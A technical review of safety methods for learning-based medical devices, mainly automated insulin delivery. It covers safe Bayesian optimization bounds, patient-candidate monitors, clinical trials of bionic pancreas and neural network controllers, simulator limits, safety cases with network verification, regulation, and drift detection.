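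*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports a later experiment to find settings that activate particular muscles. The researchers started the algorithm with data from 132 trials with ordinary therapy settings, then restricted it to electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds. Sensors recorded the muscle response, and the patient and therapists scored safety after each trial.

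This experiment suggests that the method is practical under supervision, but a single patient provides little evidence about rare harm. The search would also be much slower with insulin. If each night allowed one test, the 132 starting trials alone would take more than four months, and the patient's insulin sensitivity could change in that time.

The effects of brain stimulation are also often small compared with the noise. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) simulated patients with realistically noisy responses. When the best setting changed the outcome by less than 0.3 standard deviations, standard methods often failed to find it, even after 1,200 trials. The algorithms tested too many settings at the edges of the permitted range, where uncertainty was highest.

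Frequent tests at the edge of the safe range are worrying if that edge is only an estimate, because slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge gave the algorithms each simulated patient's true safety limit, so their simulations don't measure this danger. Their remedy, steering the search away from the edges, worked for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations. But they had designed the simulated responses to fade near the edges, which favors such a remedy.

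*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* adjusted the current for six rats during a task and found a setting that shortened reaction times in each.

### A guarantee that needs an unknown constant

SafeOpt comes with a proof that it avoids unsafe settings with high probability. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, accept the proof but argue that users cannot meet its conditions. One valid choice of the caution factor is

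$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

The second term allows for measurement noise. $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure, and $K_t$ contains the assumed similarities between the settings tried so far.

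The difficulty is choosing $B$, an upper bound on the norm of the unknown safety function. The norm is larger for functions with large or rapid changes, relative to the similarity rule that the Gaussian process uses. Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways to express the norm and find none that lets engineers calculate it from what they could realistically know. A physician may know roughly how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose, but nobody has an estimate of the norm for that patient.

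Software has therefore usually fixed $\beta$ at a value such as 2, 3 or 4. If the true norm is 10, the formula requires a $\beta$ above 10. Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run, and set the tolerated probability of failure in the formula to 1 percent.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance reached |
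|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

Even when the average rate of unsafe runs across functions is low, more than a quarter of runs on a particular function can be unsafe. In medicine, that function would correspond to a patient for whom the method is a bad choice from the start. A generous bound is safe, but it often prevents the algorithm from moving beyond the starting settings.

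LoSBO, in the last row, is Fiedler and colleagues' own solution. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try, but no longer to decide which settings are safe. If a test at $x$ gave the result $y$, and the measurement error is at most $E$, LoSBO permits a new setting $x'$ only if

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$$

The true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can drop by at most $L\,|x-x'|$ between $x$ and $x'$, so the true value at $x'$ is at least $y-E-L\,|x-x'|$. This makes safety certain rather than probable, and a poor choice of $\beta$ can only slow the search.

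But LoSBO needs a correct $L$. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the artificial functions and added 10 percent, so the zeros in the table do not show how the method performs when a user has to guess. They rightly argue that practitioners can judge a slope more easily than a norm, but for insulin the slope is the patient's insulin sensitivity, which the device is trying to learn. A developer would have to use the highest sensitivity in the population, a worst-case limit that is as hard to establish here as in worst-case control. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also notes that finding a bound on the slope is not easy in practice.

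Other researchers have largely accepted the criticism and tried to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves the resulting algorithm safe. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues this work. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the fixed $\beta$ with intervals that remain valid for several kinds of noise. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at every trial by another method, but still needs a safe starting point.

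Estimates of this kind still require the untested settings to resemble the tested ones. If a patient's glucose falls gently over the first three dose steps and steeply after the fourth, data from the first three will suggest that the response is smooth and harmless. The steep part lies outside the safe set, so the algorithm has no data from it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that without assumptions about the structure of the unknown system, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

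Another approach allows some unsafe trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that lets the user set a tolerated rate of safety violations and adjusts how cautiously it chooses trials as results come in. This avoids the norm bound, but even a low rate of violations is acceptable only if each one does little harm. The method may therefore suit a device whose violations cause a moment of uncomfortable stimulation, but not one that could give an overnight insulin overdose.

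### Ten thousand candidate patients during surgery

A device can also keep many possible descriptions of the patient and discard those that do not fit the data. Patients A and B from the earlier example had the same glucose reading but needed different treatment. A candidate-set monitor would keep both descriptions and raise an alarm if either one led to danger.

*Data-driven Adaptive Safety Monitoring Using Virtual Subjects in Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2016) presents such a monitor for heart surgery. Patients received insulin directly into a vein and did not eat, and staff measured glucose every 30 minutes. The underlying physiological model has 20 parameters, most of which nobody can measure in an individual patient. The standard diabetes simulator had only 300 virtual patients, too few for building the monitor, so Chen and colleagues drew 1.5 million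 random parameter sets and kept 10,000 whose predictions were spread evenly over a wide range of glucose levels.

Before each new dose, the monitor does the following:

1. It simulates all 10,000 candidates with the insulin the patient has received so far and ranks them by how closely they match the patient's past glucose readings.
2. Starting with the best match, it predicts each candidate's next glucose reading under the proposed dose.
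3. It stops adding candidates when their predictions span more than 60 mg/dL, or more than 30 if the lowest prediction is 110 or below.
4. It raises an alarm if the lowest prediction is below 100 mg/dL.

When a reading falls outside the predicted range, the monitor discards the earlier readings and starts again. This lets it adapt to sudden changes in insulin sensitivity during surgery, which the hospital's anesthesiologists attributed to factors such as body temperature and stress.

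Chen and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying the records of 51 patients with type 1 diabetes. It predicted 24 of the 25 readings below 100 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 96 percent. It also gave 24 false alarms, about 0.5 per surgery, so half of all its alarms were false. The 144 predictions covered 72 hours in total, so the monitor gave an average of one false alarm every three hours.

The sensitivity estimate is based on only 25 events, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 80 to 99.9 percent, even assuming the events were independent. The threshold of 100 mg/dL is well above hypoglycemia. Clinicians at the hospital start to take precautions at that level and consider glucose critical below 60. The study does not report how well the monitor predicts glucose below 60. The monitor needs two readings before it can start, so it cannot check the first dose.

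The rule for adding candidates also prevents a formal guarantee. The designer fixes the approximate width of the predicted range, so the range does not widen when many different candidates fit the patient equally well. It also narrows near the danger zone to reduce false alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge having no statistical guarantee that their candidates represent all real patients.

### The insulin system that needs only body weight

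The iLet bionic pancreas, made by Beta Bionics, is a device in everyday use that starts from a population prior. The user enters their body weight, and the device starts dosing without a warm-up period or any information about earlier insulin doses. It then adapts continually to the user's needs. For meals, the user selects the type of meal and whether it contains less carbohydrate than usual, the usual amount, or more. The device delivers about 75 percent of the estimated meal insulin at once. The user cannot change any dose but can move the glucose target from 120 mg/dL to 110 or 130.

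*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports a 13-week trial at 16 US centers. Researchers randomly assigned 219 people to the device and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a CGM. Participants were 6 to 79 years old and had used insulin for at least a year. In the usual-care group, 30 percent already had a hybrid automated system. The table includes glycated hemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous weeks.

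| Outcome | Bionic pancreas | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated hemoglobin, start → week 13 | 7.9% → 7.3% | 7.7% → 7.7% |
| Time in range, before → during the trial | 51% → 65% | 51% → 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL during the trial | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe lows | 10, in 10 people | 3, in 2 people |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

After adjustment, the device added 11 percentage points to time in range, or 2.6 hours a day. The 95 percent interval for extra time below 54 mg/dL extended up to 0.04 percentage points, about half a minute a day. This is good evidence that a weight-based start followed by adaptation can work without increasing low glucose on average.

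The trial was too small to show whether the device raises or lowers the risk of severe lows. If the events were independent, the counts would be compatible with a rate anywhere from less than half to about nine times that of usual care. Russell and colleagues point out that both groups had lower rates than a large US patient registry. But a device that learns from each user is most likely to make mistakes in the first days, and averages over 13 weeks can hide them. The improvement in glucose was already visible in the first four weeks.

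Two children fell outside the range of patients the designers expected. Their glucose stayed high for long periods even though the device was giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed, and doctors prescribed an additional long-acting insulin. The limit protects other users from an overdose, but it would have kept the device from reaching a sufficient dose for these two children however much more data it collected.

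Equipment failures were a more common problem than dosing limits. The device group reported 214 episodes of high glucose, nearly all caused by failures of the tube and needle that deliver the insulin, while the usual-care group reported 2. The comparison is unfair because only the device group had to report such failures. Overall, the device group spent less time with high glucose than the usual-care group.

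Afterward, 90 of the 107 people in the usual-care group used the device for 13 weeks. According to the congress summary *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, their time in range rose and their time below 70 mg/dL fell. One adult had two severe lows during usual care and two more with the device. One child developed ketoacidosis after the infusion set failed.

### Designing the experiment and the algorithm together

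How much a device learns about a patient depends on the doses it tries. In the example with nightly half units, a full unit would halve the error of each sensitivity estimate, so one night with a full unit would be as informative as four nights with half units. But if glucose starts at 150 mg/dL, a full unit would take the unusually sensitive patient to 50 mg/dL, compared with 100 for a half unit. A better protocol might begin with half units and switch to full units only for patients whose first results show ordinary or low sensitivity.

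Under this protocol, the full-unit data would come only from less sensitive patients, so a predictor trained on the pooled data could underestimate the drop in glucose per unit at larger doses. The developer has to plan the training method together with the protocol, for example by giving the predictor each patient's earlier results.

Weimer argues that developers often plan a device's learned component and its safety argument almost separately, which raises costs and exposes patients to more risk. His project, which runs from April 2024 to March 2029, aims to connect them at three stages. Before an experiment, developers would use new design methods to choose data that serve both. During the experiment, software would record the data in a form that reveals any later tampering, making it harder to drop a patient with unfavorable results unnoticed. Afterward, developers would combine the new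 data with historical evidence to support the strongest safety claim that the evidence justifies.

Weimer plans to test these methods in industrial medical systems. His public project description sets out these aims but lists no results yet.

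## Simulated patients, trials and the case for approval

Before a new insulin algorithm treats anyone, its developers usually run it on virtual patients, each a physiological model with its own set of parameter values. If that goes well, they test the algorithm on volunteers under supervision. They must then combine the results into an argument that a regulator can examine. An error in the virtual patients can go undetected through approval if the trials are too small to expose it.

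### How the UVA/Padova simulator was built

The best-known virtual patients come from the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padua (Padova). The developers started with a model of how healthy people process a meal, whose parameters they had estimated in 204 people. They then changed the model and the spread of its parameters to represent type 1 diabetes. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes linked parts for the stomach, the gut, glucose and insulin, which make the model considerably more detailed than the minimal model.

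The developers then created 300 simulated patients. They drew 100 adults at random from the joint distribution of the parameters, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019). Sampling this way means that values that tend to occur together in people also tend to do so in the simulator. The developers added 100 children with higher insulin sensitivity and 100 adolescents with lower sensitivity. Further models imitate the errors of real glucose sensors and the small separate doses of real pumps. According to the review *Diabetes Technology*, a device developer can connect any sensor, pump and algorithm and simulate a day in less than two seconds.

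In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop insulin algorithms, so developers could use simulations when applying for permission to test an algorithm on people. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) sets out test procedures for such applications.

The FDA did not accept the simulator as a substitute for human trials. *Diabetes Technology* likewise warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and eliminate poor designs. Simulation is also useful for studying rare hazards that researchers could not ethically create in volunteers. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* mentions large calibration errors, lost sensor data and mistakes in counting carbohydrates.

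### What the virtual patients lacked

The 2008 version of the simulator underestimated hypoglycemia, the danger that insulin algorithms most need to avoid. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (2014) that lows were much more frequent in real closed-loop trials. The developers submitted a corrected version to the FDA in 2013. As Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues describe in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014), it makes insulin more effective once glucose falls below a threshold and adds glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose.

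Patient B shows how much the missing effect could matter. With constant insulin action of 0.02 per minute, B's glucose settles at 64 mg/dL. If insulin became 50 percent more effective below 70 mg/dL, and glucagon did not respond, it would settle at

$$\frac{0.028\times 110}{0.028+0.03}\approx 53\ \text{mg/dL}$$

A simulator without the effect would report a mild low where the real patient had a clinically serious one.

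In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal also produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. However, *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* tested its controller on a commercial version with 33 simulated patients and no daily variation, and acknowledges that this limits what its simulations of several meals can show.

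*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the FDA-accepted simulator also does not represent physical activity. Some researchers have added it, using a study of healthy people in which exercise almost doubled insulin sensitivity. For patient A, doubling insulin sensitivity would lower the level at which glucose settles from 81 to 64 mg/dL. An algorithm could pass every test in the standard simulator and still be unsafe for someone who runs after dinner.

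### What a million simulated patients prove

Suppose a developer simulates a million patients for one day each, and none comes to harm. At two seconds per simulated day, this takes about 23 days on one computer. The zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the daily harm rate. This bound is correct for patients drawn independently from the simulator's distribution.

Real patients include some whom the simulator cannot represent. Let $u$ be their share, $p_{\text{out}}$ their harm rate and $p_{\text{in}}$ the harm rate among everyone else. The real harm rate is

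$$p_{\text{real}}=(1-u)\,p_{\text{in}}+u\,p_{\text{out}}$$

If 1 user in 100 exercises hard that day and the algorithm harms 10 percent of them, the second term alone is 1 in 1,000, over 300 times the bound from the simulation. Increasing the simulation to a billion virtual patients would not reveal the problem, because none of them exercises.

The developer has to study real people to put an upper bound on $u$. If the simulator can reproduce everything observed in 100 users, $u$ could still be as high as 3 percent. Without further knowledge, the developer cannot rule out that the algorithm harms everyone in that 3 percent, so the bound on the real harm rate is also about 3 percent. A trial in which the same 100 people came to no harm would have given that bound without any simulation.

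Even this assumes that the simulator models the other patients accurately and includes them in realistic proportions. A simulated bound can also be too optimistic even for the virtual patients. If the developer reuses the 300 standard patients, a million runs test each one about 3,300 times. When harm depends mainly on the patient's physiology, the sample size is effectively 300, so the bound on the share of vulnerable virtual patients is 1 percent. The bound is 3 percent for the 100 children and almost 9 percent for the commercial version's 33 patients.

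### Simulated glucose compared with real glucose

Visentin and colleagues compared the simulator's glucose traces with those from a clinical trial and concluded that they match. This is important evidence because a model could reproduce laboratory measurements of insulin and still mispredict a person's glucose when they eat dinner. However, the team that built the simulator also carried out the comparison, and an independent group might have chosen harder tests.

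A match between groups is also limited evidence of safety. Simulated and real patients can have the same average glucose and spread even if no virtual patient responds to a dose as any real patient would. A safety claim depends on the lowest glucose values, which are rare in a clinical trial, and on what happens when a new algorithm gives doses that the trial's algorithm would not have given.

Resalat and colleagues checked their exercise simulator more directly. They built their virtual population from data on 20 people with type 1 diabetes who ate different meals and exercised. They created a virtual twin of each person and compared how long the person and the twin spent in the target glucose range. This tests individuals as well as averages, but 20 people is a small sample for finding unusual responses to exercise. A person and their twin can also spend the same time in range even if their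 glucose falls to different lows.

### A neural network that copies a tested controller

The clearest test in people of a neural network that doses insulin is a randomized crossover trial published in 2024 by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia. Each participant received both treatments, so the researchers could compare each person's results under one treatment with the same person's results under the other.

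Kovatchev's team trained the network to copy an existing algorithm that uses model predictive control. UVA had already tested that algorithm in three randomized trials, according to the protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023). The training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days, or more than 12,000 years, as Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomized trials. This avoids the shortage of patient data because the original algorithm can supply an answer for any situation the researchers simulate, although that answer is right only in the sense that it is what the original would do.

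Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes who already used automated insulin delivery stayed at a hotel and used each algorithm for 20 hours while following their daily routines as closely as possible, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024).

| Outcome | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.3% |
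| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130 mg/dL | 132 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 milliseconds | 8.3 milliseconds |

After adjustment, time in range differed by 0.63 percentage points, or about 8 minutes in 20 hours. The researchers also ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs, and the recommended insulin rates differed by 0.031 units an hour on average, about 3 percent of a basal rate of 1 unit an hour.

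The trial therefore supports the claim that the network doses much like the original in ordinary conditions, so some of the original's safety record applies to the network. It provides much less evidence about rare harm. None of the 15 participants had an adverse event, but with so few people the upper bound on the risk of one during a single session is 18 percent.

The average difference also does not limit the largest one. A difference of 0.031 units an hour adds up to 0.62 units per person over 20 hours. In principle, that whole difference could occur in a single dose, which would lower the glucose of a patient with average sensitivity by about 31 mg/dL. A network verifier could bound the difference between the network and the original algorithm for every input in a stated range, if it can handle the original algorithm's calculations.

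Kovatchev wants later versions to learn from the wearer's data. The network would then no longer be a copy of the original algorithm, so its developers could not rely on that algorithm's trials.

### Other trials of learned systems

A newer UVA system, AIDANET, uses a neural network that fits in 11 kilobytes of storage. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) compared a week on AIDANET with a week of usual care in six adults living at home. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the participants' usual care was a commercial hybrid system, and that average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with usual care. Participants spent 67.7 percent of the time in range when they did not announce meals, and 70.5 percent with a simplified meal dose.

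AIDANET's network also imitates an earlier algorithm, and 99 percent of its small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's. If the device doses every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent is about three doses a day. None of the deviations occurred below 70 mg/dL, but a dose given at 120 mg/dL can also cause low glucose an hour later. The researchers monitored participants remotely and did not test whether the glucose differences could be due to chance.

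Other trials gave the learned component a different role. The table shows three that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed.

| System | Time on each treatment | Time in range, learned system | Time in range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller that uses smartwatch data on exercise | 76 hours | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| Dose advice to hospital physicians, type 2 diabetes | 5 days | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| PEPPER, dose advice to patients, type 1 diabetes | 12 weeks | 62.5% | 58.4% |

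In the exercise trial, both systems used a neural network as part of a shield, to predict low glucose and suspend insulin. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.3 percent of a 12-hour clinic session with the new controller and 2.5 percent with the comparison system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In both advice systems, a person decided whether to accept each recommendation. Hospital physicians adopted 98.9 percent of them but could have rejected a dangerous dose. PEPPER users accepted a median of 87 percent, and built-in safety limits restricted about 5 percent of the recommended doses. In a trial of another adaptive calculator, ABC4D, 33 people with type 1 diabetes accepted 78.7 percent of its meal doses, compared with 93.5 percent for an ordinary calculator. ABC4D did not improve time in range. Safety results from such trials do not transfer to a closed loop that delivers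 every dose it calculates.

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted insulin systems are safe and feasible but warn about small samples and short follow-up. The warning deserves more weight, because among the seven trials, the longest in which a neural network set the doses lasted a week per treatment and had six participants. Even if none of the six had a severe low, the upper bound on the risk in that week would be 39 percent.

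Trials of conventional algorithms have been much larger. *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* followed 101 children for 16 weeks. Time in range rose from 53 to 67 percent with the closed loop and from 51 to 55 percent with a sensor and an ordinary pump. *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults* followed 75 people for another year after their randomized trial.

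Developers can prepare for a trial by testing a new algorithm on existing patient records, without exposing anyone to it. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* tested a learned meal detector in simulations and then on more than 115,000 recorded meals from 150 users before testing it in people.

### Safeguards in commercial insulin systems

Commercial systems have relied on learning only to a limited extent. Control-IQ, for example, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a simple linear regression, according to *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. The main protection comes from restrictions on what the algorithm may do:

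- The pump stops when it has delivered a maximum amount of insulin.
- It suspends insulin when measured or predicted glucose falls below a threshold.
- It switches to a safe mode when it can no longer control glucose reliably, for instance after losing the sensor signal.
- The user announces meals, so a person triggers most of the large doses.

The last safeguard is requiring patients to give meal doses by hand, as they did with the first commercial hybrid system, which the FDA approved in 2016 (NEJM Journal Watch). Removing this step would make life easier for users, but the algorithm would then have to decide by itself on doses large enough to cause severely low blood sugar.

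### The structure of a safety case for insulin delivery

A safety case is supposed to connect such safeguards, simulations and trials to one claim. Maryam Bagheri and colleagues at UVA built an early example for an insulin system with a learned glucose predictor. They drew it as a diagram in which each claim rests on narrower claims, and the lowest ones rest on evidence:

1. The insulin system is safe and effective. This requires a safe sensor, a safe pump, a safe controller and safe interactions between them. Bagheri and colleagues assume that others have examined everything except the controller.
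2. The controller is safe and effective. They split this into a claim about the dosing algorithm, which may assume accurate glucose predictions, and a claim about the predictor.
3. The predictor is safe and effective. This requires both safe development and safe integration into the device.
4. Development was sound. The developer has to show that the technical requirements express what the patient needs, that the network meets them, and that the data and training process were adequate.

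The split between predictor and dosing algorithm makes the argument manageable, because different experts can examine each part. But the argument holds only if the dosing algorithm assumes the same claim that was proved for the predictor. Suppose the algorithm is safe as long as every forecast is within 10 mg/dL of the true value. Bagheri's team measured a root-mean-square error of 3.03 mg/dL in simulation, far below their limit of 12. Even if the errors follow a bell curve, about one forecast in 1,000 would still be off by more than 10 mg/dL, which is about two a week with a forecast every five minutes.

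The split also cannot fully separate the two parts, because the dosing algorithm determines which situations the predictor faces.

Bagheri and colleagues mark each place in the diagram where the developer must choose between a claim for one patient and a claim for a population. A population claim needs data from the full range of intended users. A claim for one patient can use that person's insulin sensitivity and narrower limits, but the data it needs do not exist on the first day of use. A device that adapts would therefore have to start with a population claim and later replace it with an individual one. The researchers list as an open problem how to make safety cases for systems that keep learning.

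### Did the training data suffice?

Bagheri and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They tested data from a free version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which simulated 30 virtual patients for 40 days each.

| Requirement | Their finding |
|---|---|
| The data represent type 1 diabetes and a real sensor's format | met |
| They cover the ages and weights of all intended users | violated if the device is for everyone, since the data contain no elderly patients and nobody above 118 kg |
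| They include varied meals and exercise | partly met, because exercise is missing |
| They represent users' sex and ethnicity, and include illness | uncertain |
| They include patients with frequent low and high glucose and ketoacidosis | met |
| They contain comparable numbers of samples of each kind | violated |

This test is useful because it exposes several gaps before any patient is at risk. But the fifth finding is overstated. Only 0.11 percent of the samples were hypoglycemic, or about 250 readings (21 hours) in 800 simulated patient-days. That is too few to call frequent, and the percentages do not show any ketoacidosis.

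The team had also removed 10 of the 30 virtual patients, including half of the children, because their simulated glucose became negative, which is physically impossible. But these patients had probably received far too much insulin for the model to handle, so removing them may have removed much of the information about dangerously low glucose. A developer should at least find out why these simulations failed before claiming that the remaining 20 patients represent the population.

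### The properties verified on the network

Bagheri and colleagues then used network verifiers to check whether the predictor's behavior is consistent with physiology. When they allowed the full range of values in the data, every property failed, although the average error was small. They then narrowed the ranges and changed the thresholds by trial and error. They also compared their small network with a larger one that has 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers.

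| Property | Glucose readings allowed (mg/dL) | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose changes by at most 20 mg/dL between readings | 130 to 180 | holds | holds |
| The same | 109 to 180 | holds | holds, after 16 days of computing |
| After insulin at the start of the hour, prediction at most 230 | 212 to 230 | fails | holds |
| After insulin at the end of the hour, prediction at most 230 | 211 to 220 | holds | holds |
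| After insulin at the end of the hour, prediction below 220 | 212 to 222 | holds | fails |
| After a meal, prediction above 210 | 180 only | fails | holds |
| After a meal, prediction above 200 | 180 only | holds | holds |
| The same | 180 to 183 | fails | holds |

The insulin and meal checks use predictions for 30 minutes ahead. Neither network is better in every respect, so a developer who retrains or enlarges a network has to repeat the checks. A verified property can also be fragile. One that held for the small network when readings were exactly 180 failed when readings up to 183 were allowed.

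The properties that hold are weak evidence of safety. None of the checks in the table covers readings below 109 mg/dL, where a wrong prediction is most dangerous. A predictor that ignored insulin and repeated the last reading would pass the fourth check, because a reading of at most 220 is also below 230. When researchers adjust a property until the network satisfies it, the result describes the network's behavior but does not show that the network meets a requirement chosen to protect the patient.

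Some of the requirements contain errors. One controller requirement is to give additional insulin while glucose is below target, which is the opposite of safe behavior, so the word "not" is probably missing. The formula for glucose after a bolus requires a later prediction to exceed the first by a threshold, so if the threshold is positive, predicted glucose must rise. The requirements for the delay before insulin works and the time when insulin in the blood peaks have the same formula, although the network does not predict insulin in the blood. Bagheri and colleagues nevertheless consider the translation from patient needs to formulas justified. A verifier cannot find such mistakes because it checks the network against whatever formula it is given, so someone who knows diabetes has to read the formulas.

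### The missing part on integration

Bagheri and colleagues leave the claim about safe integration undeveloped because it involves runtime assessment, which they place outside the paper's scope. To support that claim, a developer would have to show that the device detects inputs outside the verified ranges, switches to a fallback in time and still predicts well once its forecasts determine the doses.

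The gap is large for the small network, because the check on the speed of glucose changes applies only to readings from 109 to 180 mg/dL. A device that relied on it would need another rule whenever glucose fell below 109 mg/dL, which happens to most users every day. There is also no evidence yet for the claim about the dosing algorithm. The paper presents its results as preliminary, and its main value is the diagram, which makes these omissions easy to see.

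### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The FDA has encouraged safety cases for some time. Bagheri and colleagues cite its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which suggests that manufacturers submit one. They also say the agency's most important requirement for automated insulin systems is that the device must not make low or high glucose more frequent or more severe. Several newer documents deal more directly with models and learned software.

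| Rules | Thin data | Shifting data |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices (2023) | define the intended patients and determine how much they vary | consider worst-case clinical conditions |
| FDA guidance on the credibility of simulation (2023) | compare the model with real data, with more evidence where errors could do more harm | justify differences between the tested conditions and the intended use |
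| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (2025) | use representative data, keep test data separate and report results for subgroups | plan how to monitor performance in use |
| FDA guidance on pre-approved change plans (2024) | state which data an update will use and what results it must achieve | allow updates that the manufacturer described in advance |
| EU AI Act | use relevant and sufficiently representative data | monitor the system after sale and control feedback loops in systems that keep learning |

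FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers who depart from it must convince the agency another way. None of these documents sets a minimum number of patients for a learned component.

The guidance on simulation ties a model's credibility to a specific use. A manufacturer has to state the question the model will help answer, how strongly the decision depends on the model, and how serious a wrong decision would be. By this standard, the UVA/Padova simulator can be credible for comparing meal doses but unsuitable for showing that an algorithm is safe during exercise. The guidance covers models built on physical or physiological principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning models, so a virtual patient learned purely from data needs another justification.

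Without a pre-approved change plan, a manufacturer whose predictor gets worse because of drift may need a new application before it can release a significant update. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and it assesses their benefits and risks. For a glucose predictor, the manufacturer might propose retraining for each new sensor model and releasing the update only if it catches as many lows as before in every age group. The plan cannot extend the device to patients outside its approved use, and it covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw.

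The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent conformity assessment. This would include most systems that dose insulin automatically. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for AI in such products to August 2028, but its existing medical device law continues to apply. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Insulin pump manufacturers will have to explain what effective oversight means when the user is asleep and no one else is present.

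### Detecting drift after release

After release, a manufacturer can have data from many more patients than any trial. Suppose a fault raises the rate of severe lows from 1 to 2 per 1,000 users a year. Among 1,000 users, the expected number would rise from one to two, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 47,740 adults in the Omnipod 5 record, it would rise from about 48 to 95. But patients would already have had those extra lows, and the manufacturer would learn of them only if users or hospitals reported them.

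Prediction errors give an earlier warning, because a device can check an hour-ahead glucose forecast after an hour. A common way to watch such a measure is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), the change detector that served as a comparison for the shunt monitor. It adds up how far the measure exceeds its normal level:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's value, $\mu$ is the normal value and $k$ is an allowance for small fluctuations. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit.

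Suppose forecast intervals normally miss 5 percent of the time, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points and the limit is 3. If a new sensor raises the miss rate to 6.5 percent, the sum grows by 1 each week and the alarm comes in the fourth week. If instead one user in ten has a faulty sensor and a miss rate of 15 percent, the overall rate is 6 percent and the alarm comes in the seventh week. A separate sum for each production line would trigger the alarm in the first week. A manufacturer that monitors only the average therefore reacts late to the kind of fault that affected the Libre 3 sensors.

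Separate sums for many groups create more opportunities for false alarms, and rates in small groups fluctuate more. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested CUSUM on artificial data for 16 disease prediction tasks, where it tracked differences in error rates between patient groups. Its false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients the researchers had generated than on the disease. A limit tuned on one set did not work reliably on another. Because the data were artificial, the study cannot show how often this would happen in hospitals, but a manufacturer should expect to set the limit again for each new population.

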